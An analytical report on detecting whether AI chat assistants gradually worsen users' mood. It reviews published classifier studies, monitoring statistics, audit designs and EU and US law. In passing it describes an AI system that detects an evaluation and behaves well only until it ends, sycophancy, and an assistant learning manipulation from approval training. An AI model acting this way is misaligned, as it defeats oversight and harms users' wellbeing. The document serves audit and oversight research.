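Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each classifier prompts a language model with a question, such as whether the user prefers chatbots to people for emotional discussions, and the model outputs yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers first check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 use narrower questions and run only if a related broad classifier returns yes. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion.

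No person read the conversations. The system kept only the labels, each tied to an internal user identifier, so the researchers could connect one person's conversations over time and link them to a survey. They focused on two groups of people who talk to ChatGPT aloud. One was a random sample, and the other was "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day.

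The survey drew 4,076 responses, but only about 400 respondents could be matched to enough English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad labels more often. This suggests that the labels reflect real differences between users, although the survey asked what people thought of ChatGPT, not how they felt in general.

The researchers then followed about 6,000 power users over three months. For most labels, the typical user triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of conversations. Users in the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. These people would barely affect an average across the whole platform.

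Phang and colleagues also calculated the daily share of each user's conversations that triggered a label, and fitted a straight line to each user's results. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. This is the nearest published example of monitoring individuals for a trend. However, people entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use, so some of the falling lines may only reflect a return to normal. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the rises.

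The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of examples but give no error rate. They describe one bias in their analysis of the 28-day trial run with MIT. The classifiers checked messages one at a time, and a whole conversation got a label if any message in it did. If 1% of harmless messages are labelled by mistake, a harmless conversation of 10 messages has a 10% chance of a false label, and one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. Correcting for length lowered their scores somewhat but didn't change the overall pattern.

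### What the published rates count

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counted conversations in which people sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic or sexual roleplay. It also rated the tone of users' messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), leaving out roleplay. In every other category, the last three messages were slightly more positive on average than the first three. Anthropic found the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but noted that people may open with a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language. The woman in the earlier example might thank her assistant at the end of every conversation and still feel worse an hour later.

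*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort someone's beliefs or to replace their own value judgements and actions with the AI's. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or higher, compared with under 1% of those on software.

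OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a crisis or of unusual attachment in a given week. Platformer calculated that a rate of 0.15% amounts to 1.2 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised the user count to more than 900 million but did not update the rates. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) instead measured the assistant's behaviour, specifically how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked what to do in their personal lives.

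| Analysis | Data | Main rates | Published check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | Over 3 million conversations | Under 1% of conversations for most power users, over 50% for a few | Small set of examples, no error rate |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | 4.46 million conversations from April 2025 | Emotional use: 2.9% of conversations | Agreed with human raters on conversation type 84.3% of the time |
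| OpenAI, October 2025 | Sample size not given | Per week: possible psychosis or mania, 0.07% of users; suicidal planning or intent, 0.15%; heightened attachment, 0.15% | No error rate |
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 | Severe distortion of beliefs: 0.076% of conversations; severe vulnerability: about 0.3% | Over 95% within one level of the human rating; screening kept almost 90% of relevant conversations |
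| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 639,000 conversations, filtered for unique users | Sycophancy: 9% of guidance conversations, 25% of those on relationships | Manual check of a small subset |

The 95% in the fourth row is less impressive than it looks because there are only four levels. A program that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

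When a label is rare, false positives can also easily outnumber correct flags. Suppose 0.15% of users are unusually attached, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 5,000 wrongly, so the company would report a rate of 0.63%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but readers can't correct for them without the error rates.

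A constant error would matter less if the company only wanted to know whether a problem was growing. But OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable. Sharma and colleagues applied the same labels across a whole year to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether this was because of changes in the models, the users, or the kind of person who leaves feedback. The flagged conversations also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which is another reason to worry about training on approval.

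The gloomy assistant would pass almost all of these checks. Its remarks about job applicants and family quarrels are true, and Sharma and colleagues assign the level "none" to replies that are accurate and suitably humble. The labels that Phang and colleagues apply to the assistant's messages cover behaviour such as using pet names, claiming sentience and making demands on the user, but none of them covers being gloomier than necessary.

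### Following one person over months

Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, so they may miss patterns that emerge over time. It suggests studying individual users. OpenAI has begun to connect conversations through "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones for a limited time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). These notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not ordinary low mood.

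A company could look for a slow shift in a user's mood by rating the tone of their messages in each session and averaging the ratings by week. A line fitted to these averages would show the user's trend, as in the study of power users. Subtracting the change among similar users would remove the effects of news and seasons. The company could then use a cumulative-sum alarm, which adds up small drops and goes off when the total passes a set threshold.

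In the invented example below, all tone scores are changes from a baseline period, in units of the woman's usual week-to-week variation (one SD). The gap is how much further her tone has fallen than that of similar users. Each week the program adds the gap to a running total and subtracts an allowance of 0.5, so that minor dips don't build up. The total can't go below zero, and the program raises an alarm when it passes 4.

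| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her tone | −0.3 | −1.2 | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Similar users | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | **4.3** |

No single week is remarkable, but the alarm sounds in week 8. It sounds this early because the average gap is a full SD. The 2-point fall in the earlier diary example would be only about 0.27 SD of her weekly averages, so the alarm would take about 70 weeks on average to detect it. Tuning the settings to such a small shift would reduce this to about 50 weeks without adding false alarms. Both estimates assume that her tone tracks her mood perfectly.

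A user whose mood hasn't changed would set off this alarm about once every 340 weeks. Among 100 million users, that means roughly 300,000 false alarms a week.

Comparing her with similar users can also hide the effect the company is looking for. If their assistant is equally gloomy, their tone falls too and the gap disappears. And if her assistant was gloomy from the first day, her baseline already includes its effect. The company would need a holdout group to detect the effect in either case.

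### Why tone is a poor guide to mood

Counting emotion words worked badly on Facebook posts. Language models may do better, since human judges did, but a model's ratings depend on its instructions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) shows that the company instructed its classifier to rate only the feeling expressed and ignore the subject. The instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive statement. That makes sense for a study of tone, but a system that monitored people's moods this way could miss someone in danger.

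The same classifier labelled 92.4% of a sample of film reviews correctly, but only 67.6% of tweets, where it had to choose between positive, negative and neutral. Neither test compared the labels with the writers' moods. The 28-day trial with MIT recorded both conversations and daily ratings of how positive or negative participants felt, so its data could be used to check how closely the labels match people's feelings at the time.

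Changes in who writes, and how much, can also distort the average. Suppose 100 users each have one session a week. Ten are in a low mood and write with an average tone of −0.4, while the other 90 average +0.1, so the overall average is 0.05. If the ten start writing twice as often because they want support, the overall average falls to 0.01, though nobody feels worse. Following the same people over time solves this problem, but drop-out can still bias the logs, as it does surveys.

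The assistant's tone may also affect how people write. In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside groups study Claude conversations, and early results from a University of Oxford lab show that users were more positive when Claude was warmer. This is a correlation, and the reason may be that pleasant users get warmer replies. But if people match the assistant's tone, a gloomy assistant would make their messages gloomier even if their mood stayed the same.

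Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups would be replying to assistants with different tones. A company could reduce the problem by analysing only the first message of each session, which the user writes before the assistant has said anything. The company would still need to ask a random sample of users how they feel.

### The assistant's words are easier to measure

Logs contain only indirect evidence of how users feel, but they record exactly what the assistant wrote. Each time a user mentions a worry, a company could have a classifier check whether the reply adds an unrequested discouraging remark. Suppose this happens in 25% of such conversations with the old version of the assistant and 30% with the new one. About 1,250 conversations per version would be enough to detect the difference, by the usual power calculation. Detecting the resulting shift in mood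 might take tens of thousands of people.

This would also work, though less easily, if the assistant treated only some users differently. If only 2% of users received the gloomier replies, the overall share would rise by just 0.1 percentage points. To detect that, the company would need around 3 million conversations per version, which a large platform has. Even if the company knew the normal share precisely, it could detect a change from the woman's own 180 conversations only if her share rose to about 34%.

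Someone has to think of the right label first, and people may disagree about when a reply is too discouraging. OpenAI reports that when clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The count also can't show whether the remarks affected anyone. But it could alert a company to a change in its model before enough users had answered a mood survey, and without recording anyone's feelings.

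### Would monitoring create a new danger?

The main objection to tracking individual users over time is that it creates such records. Months of tone scores could reveal a user's depression or failing marriage to a hacker or a curious employee. The scores could also be used to manipulate the user, because a program that learns which replies lower someone's mood can choose those replies as easily as avoid them.

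Companies can limit this risk. Phang and colleagues stored labels instead of conversations, and did not use the identifier to link the labels to other information about the user. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries narrow and separate from general personalisation. But the strictest protections also prevent companies from detecting slow changes. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations because of privacy restrictions, and the April 2026 study of personal guidance filtered its sample for unique users, so it could not track how individuals changed over time.

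An operator with stored conversations and a memory feature can already build an emotional profile of a user, so refusing to monitor does little to protect users from a malicious operator. A well-meaning company still has to decide whether to monitor, and its team responsible for keeping subscribers would be tempted to use a mood score built for safety.

The objection is much stronger against alarms for individuals than against comparisons between groups. Individual alarms need a long-lasting profile of an identifiable person, and the alarms would often be false. To compare two versions of an assistant, a program could calculate how each user's tone has changed, add the result to a group total and delete the individual figure. Users who want a personal alarm could opt in. Phang and colleagues similarly think users should know about experiments on emotional well-being and choose whether to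 join them.

### Would a company publish bad news?

A company that finds its assistant makes people sadder has a reason to keep quiet, as Meta allegedly did in 2020 after studying people who had stopped using Facebook. Companies do sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, reported the rise in disempowerment potential and the 25% sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have tended to pair bad news with improvements. Anthropic announced that a newer model had halved the sycophancy rate in its tests on relationship guidance, and OpenAI presented its weekly rates in a post about a safer model. Outsiders can't know how many analyses companies have left unpublished.

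Anthropic's 2026 pilot is a partial answer. Its contracts let the three outside groups publish results that were inconvenient for the company, and Anthropic released the aggregate data. It could still review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude. Anthropic explains in the appendix that it chose the groups partly because it already had relationships with them. A legal right of access would let outside groups study logs without a company's invitation.

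Even these researchers saw only categories and percentages. They tested their questions on a public set of conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Anthropic says such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

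## Outside audits and what the law lets auditors see

Researchers without a company's invitation can still study its assistant by opening their own accounts, asking users for copies of their conversations, or altering what consenting users see on their screens. All three methods are easier to use on social media feeds than on a chatbot that remembers its users.

### Test accounts

De Freitas and colleagues ran a simple audit of this kind by saying goodbye to companion apps 1,200 times, but each conversation lasted only a few exchanges. To look for a slow change, an auditor would have to play a consistent person for weeks. She might invent a woman who is applying for a job and whose sister has gone silent, open many accounts as her, and switch on the assistant's memory in a random half of them. Every account would send scripted messages each day and the same worry once a week. Raters who didn't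 know which account or week a reply came from would mark those that added an unrequested discouraging remark. The auditor could then compare the accounts with and without memory, and the first weeks with the last.

In an audit of a feed, the auditor decides whom each account follows and what it clicks, so two accounts can behave identically for weeks. An assistant, however, may ask one account about the character's sister and the other about her interview. If the auditor answers, the two accounts' histories diverge, and if the auditor ignores the questions, the character no longer sounds like a real user. A language model could play the character, but its own habits would then influence the conversation.

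Memory also makes the replies to one account resemble each other, so each adds less information. The earlier figure of 1,250 conversations per group, to detect a rise in discouraging remarks from 25% to 30%, assumed that the replies were independent. If each account sends 30 worries, one per conversation, and replies to the same account have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as many conversations, or about 163 accounts per group instead of 42. That is still feasible. But if the assistant discourages only 2% of the characters, about three of the 163 accounts will receive more discouraging replies, and the group's average will hardly change.

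A model might also detect that it is being tested. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission gives the example of a system that detects an evaluation, behaves well until the evaluation ends and then resumes its undesired behaviour. Even a perfect test would show only what the assistant writes, because the test accounts have no real users whose mood could be measured.

### Data donation

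In data donation, users hand researchers a copy of their own platform history. A participant downloads her conversations, and a program on her computer removes names and lets her delete anything she wants to keep private. She sends the rest and fills in regular mood surveys. The researchers label the assistant's replies and check whether her mood falls after the gloomier ones.

Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, argues that watchdogs can't police personalised messages because only the recipient sees them, and that these messages leave no trace. The second claim is too pessimistic, because an assistant that saves its conversations gives the user a full transcript. A donated chat history can therefore be more complete than a donated feed history, which may list what someone posted and clicked but not what the platform showed them.

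Auditors have difficulty finding something to compare a chatbot transcript with. Thousands of people see the same post on a feed, so researchers can ask which users the platform showed it to. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, partly in response to her mood. If her transcript contains gloomy replies from the chatbot and her surveys show low mood, the mood may have come first. The transcript may also omit the hidden instructions, stored memories or model version behind each reply.

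A sudden update would help, because researchers could compare the replies the same donors received before and after it. They could have studied the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 this way, but a slow drift has no single date on which to base the comparison. People willing to donate months of intimate conversations are probably also unusual. And the woman's sister, whose quarrel is in the transcript, has not consented to its donation.

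### Changing a feed without the company's help

A browser extension, a small program that users add to their browser, can change a web page before they see it, which lets outsiders run randomised experiments. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under a different title), researchers re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 consenting American X users.

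When a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model there scored each political post on eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After a delay of about three seconds, the extension displayed the re-ordered feed.

The study lasted ten days, with normal feeds for the first three. For the remaining week, one experiment pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. A parallel experiment inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day, which increased exposure by 23%. Each had its own control group with an unaltered order. Short surveys inside the feed asked people how they felt at that moment, and everyone completed a final survey the day after the experiment. These are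 the differences from the control groups:

| Outcome (0 to 100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, final survey | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Calm and excitement did not change. The study is better evidence than Facebook's 2012 experiment that the selection of posts affects feelings, because Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt instead of counting emotional words in their posts. It also resembles the months-long experiment that the Facebook research lacks, but it lasted only one week.

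The final survey found no significant effect on emotions, which Piccardi and colleagues take as a sign that the effects were short-lived. That fits the evidence that moods fade quickly. But participants rated how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, so the survey should have picked up repeated brief feelings too. It may have been too coarse, because with roughly 260 to 360 people per group, a single rating can reliably detect only a shift of 0.2 SD or more.

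About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. This figure includes the control groups, whose feeds hadn't been re-ranked, so it isn't an exact measure of how well the changes were hidden. Other participants guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

An extension could treat an assistant's replies similarly. For a random half of the participants, a language model would remove discouraging remarks they hadn't asked for, while the other half would see the original replies after the same delay. If the first half were in a better mood than the second after several weeks, the remarks had probably been lowering participants' moods.

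The assistant's memory makes this much harder than re-ranking posts. Moving a post on X doesn't change its content, but when the extension edits a reply, the assistant's record still contains the original rather than the version the woman read. If the extension deletes a remark that family quarrels can take years to heal, and the assistant refers back to it the next day, she won't know what the assistant means. Her replies also shape the assistant's later ones, so over several weeks the two groups' conversations would come to differ in coherence as well as gloominess.

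Browser extensions also miss what people do on their phones. Of the 4,293 people who started Piccardi and colleagues' screening task on one recruitment site, only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others had unsupported devices or browsers. The woman who talks to her assistant on the sofa each evening may well use a phone.

### When the platform controls the conditions

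An experiment inside the company avoids these technical problems, but outsiders must rely on the company to keep the conditions stable. The 2020 partnership between academics and Meta, which produced the study of people who left Facebook, had strong formal protections. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

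In one of the partnership's experiments, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order from late September to late December 2020. The comparison group kept Facebook's usual ranking and had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in its feed. This seemed to show that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the published study did not report the 63 emergency changes Meta made to the ranked feed during the experiment. Meta designed these temporary changes to make untrustworthy news less visible after the US election. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

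If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, not 41% less. The 22% figure overcorrects, because the changes covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

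Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, but readers thought the comparison group had Facebook's normal feed, when it had an emergency version. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. The public still does not know the exact timing or effect of most of the 63 changes.

Meta had reason enough to make the changes to prevent election misinformation, and Bagchi and colleagues do not accuse it of making them to influence the study. But they warn that a company could adjust its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it. The maker of an assistant that gives gloomy replies could make them more cheerful for a three-month audit, then change them back.

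### Does the EU ban slow emotional manipulation?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation by AI. It has applied since 2 February 2025, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as applying only when the system uses a certain kind of technique, the technique aims at or results in a material distortion of behaviour, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A plausible causal link must connect all three.

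The law covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. A gloomy sentence is not subliminal in the usual sense, since the user can read it. It could still count as purposefully manipulative, and one of the Commission's examples is background sound or images that alter people's mood. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because the guidelines cover systems that learn it from their training data or from human feedback. That would include an assistant that became manipulative through being trained for approval. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm.

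The ban requires **material distortion**, and the gloomy assistant might escape it on this point. The technique must appreciably impair a user's ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Withdrawing the job application or not calling her sister would be a decision, but feeling worse would not. The Commission also excludes "minor" influence, and each of the assistant's remarks is minor. A regulator could argue that 180 of them together amount to a material distortion, but the guidelines do not specify whether small influences add up in this way.

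The law is clearer about how significant harm can accumulate. Recital 29, an official explanation that forms part of the Act, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The guidelines add that psychological harm may build up unnoticed, and that its duration and the number of people affected help determine whether it is significant. But they also require a material effect on individuals in each case. A fall of 0.05 SD in the mood of 100 million people would probably not qualify on its own, but serious depression in a few users might, if someone could show that the assistant had caused it.

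Under the legal test, regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but the Commission allows them to consider specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised. That could help if the assistant harmed only 2% of users. Article 5(1)(b) separately protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, but being prone to worry is not on that list.

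This ban applies only if every condition is met, so a company could secretly instruct its assistant to discourage users without breaking it, if significant harm was not likely. EU consumer law may be a better fit for an assistant that lowers people's mood to keep them subscribed. Under the guidelines, a practice can be unfair if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy something, and even accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

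The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls enforcement of the Act highly fragmented. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 made it less fragmented for large chatbots by giving the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). The amendments also postponed the rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027 (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). Those rules cover emotion recognition, but the Act defines that by the use of biometric data such as a voice or face, so an assistant that infers sadness from typed messages falls outside the definition.

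### What the Digital Services Act opens up

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders ways to look for the outcomes that the AI Act bans. The DSA's strictest duties apply to designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 no chatbot designated in its own right has to meet these duties.

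| DSA article | Main requirement | Limit for detecting a mood shift |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The company assesses systemic risks every year, including serious harm to mental well-being | It largely chooses how to measure them |
| 37 | Independent auditors check compliance every year, at the company's expense | They check whether it met its duties, not how users feel |
| 40 | Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, and other qualifying researchers can use public data | It gives access to data, not the power to order an experiment |

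It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations involve no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. Whether the duties cover the woman's evening conversations would depend on that argument, since she rarely needs her assistant to search the web.

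Article 40 also gives researchers less access to useful data from a chatbot than from a social network. They can learn a lot from public posts, but hardly any conversations with an assistant are public, so they would need approved access to private data, with safeguards for the people in it. The most useful request might be for results that contain no conversations, such as how an update affected complaints, cancellations and any mood surveys.

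### Crisis referrals in California and reminders in New York

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, focuses on suicide. From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts (Epstein Becker Green, *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*). The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue (California Legislature, *SB243*).

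The number of referrals is a poor guide to users' mood. It rises if more people are in distress, but also if the company gains users or makes its detector more sensitive. A user whose mood drops by two points on a 100-point scale would not be counted.

Outsiders would have learned more under an earlier version of the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot prompted them, and to undergo regular third-party audits and publish a summary. The final law dropped the audits.

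New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. That definition nearly fits the woman's assistant. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, and must remind users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and every three hours during a long one. The law does not require operators to measure or report users' mood.

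### A holdout with an outside auditor

None of these laws requires the most informative test, a randomised comparison of users' moods over many months. But a company could run one with a holdout group, and an outside auditor could check it. The design might work like this:

1. Before the test, the company and the auditor publish the outcome they will measure, the smallest shift they consider important and the date of the final survey.
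2. The auditor draws the random groups, so that the company can't steer contented users into one of them.
3. The company gives the auditor a sealed copy of both versions, including hidden instructions and memory settings, and logs every later change. The auditor uses test accounts to check that users are really getting these versions.
4. The auditor surveys a random sample from both groups, including people who have stopped using the assistant. The company never sees individual answers.
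5. The auditor publishes the estimated effect and its margin of error, whatever the result.

The log in the third step would prevent the kind of confusion there was over Meta's emergency changes. The company could still change its assistant for a good reason, but readers would know when it did. An auditor under Article 37 of the DSA could check such a test if OpenAI chose to include one in its risk assessment. Approved researchers could request the data under Article 40.

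The survey would be cheap for a large company. To detect a shift of 0.05 SD, the auditor would need 6,280 answers from each of the two groups, which means inviting about 1.26 million people if 1% respond. That is less than 1% of ChatGPT's search users in the EU. At an assumed $5 per answer, the auditor would pay respondents about $63,000. Running two versions for a year would cost far more, particularly if one group had to go without improvements. A companion app with only 100,000 users would get 500 answers per group at the same response rate, enough to detect only shifts of about 0.18 SD or more.

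Companies would also object to revealing their instructions and training methods. An auditor can keep these confidential and publish only the effect on mood, but the public then has to trust an auditor whom the company may be paying. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor. Secrecy towards users is harder to justify. The company should at least tell users that it compares versions and let them opt out, even though those who stay in the comparison may differ from those who leave.

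A company may also prefer not to know, because a holdout that showed a serious fall in mood would supply the causal evidence needed for a case under the AI Act. But under the Commission's guidelines, it matters whether a provider took reasonable steps to prevent harm. Regulators could give companies a legal reason to run a holdout by making clear that a properly audited one counts as such a step.

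The hardest question may be who sets the baseline. Last year's assistant could serve as one, but it may already have been gloomy. An alternative is a neutral version of the current assistant, but someone has to decide what neutral means for a person whose job application may well fail. Comparing the assistant with no assistant would avoid that decision, but the auditor would have to pay people to stop using it, as Zhao and colleagues did. The regulator or auditor should choose the baseline before the test, because the company could pick a version as gloomy as the current one, and the auditor would then truthfully report no difference.
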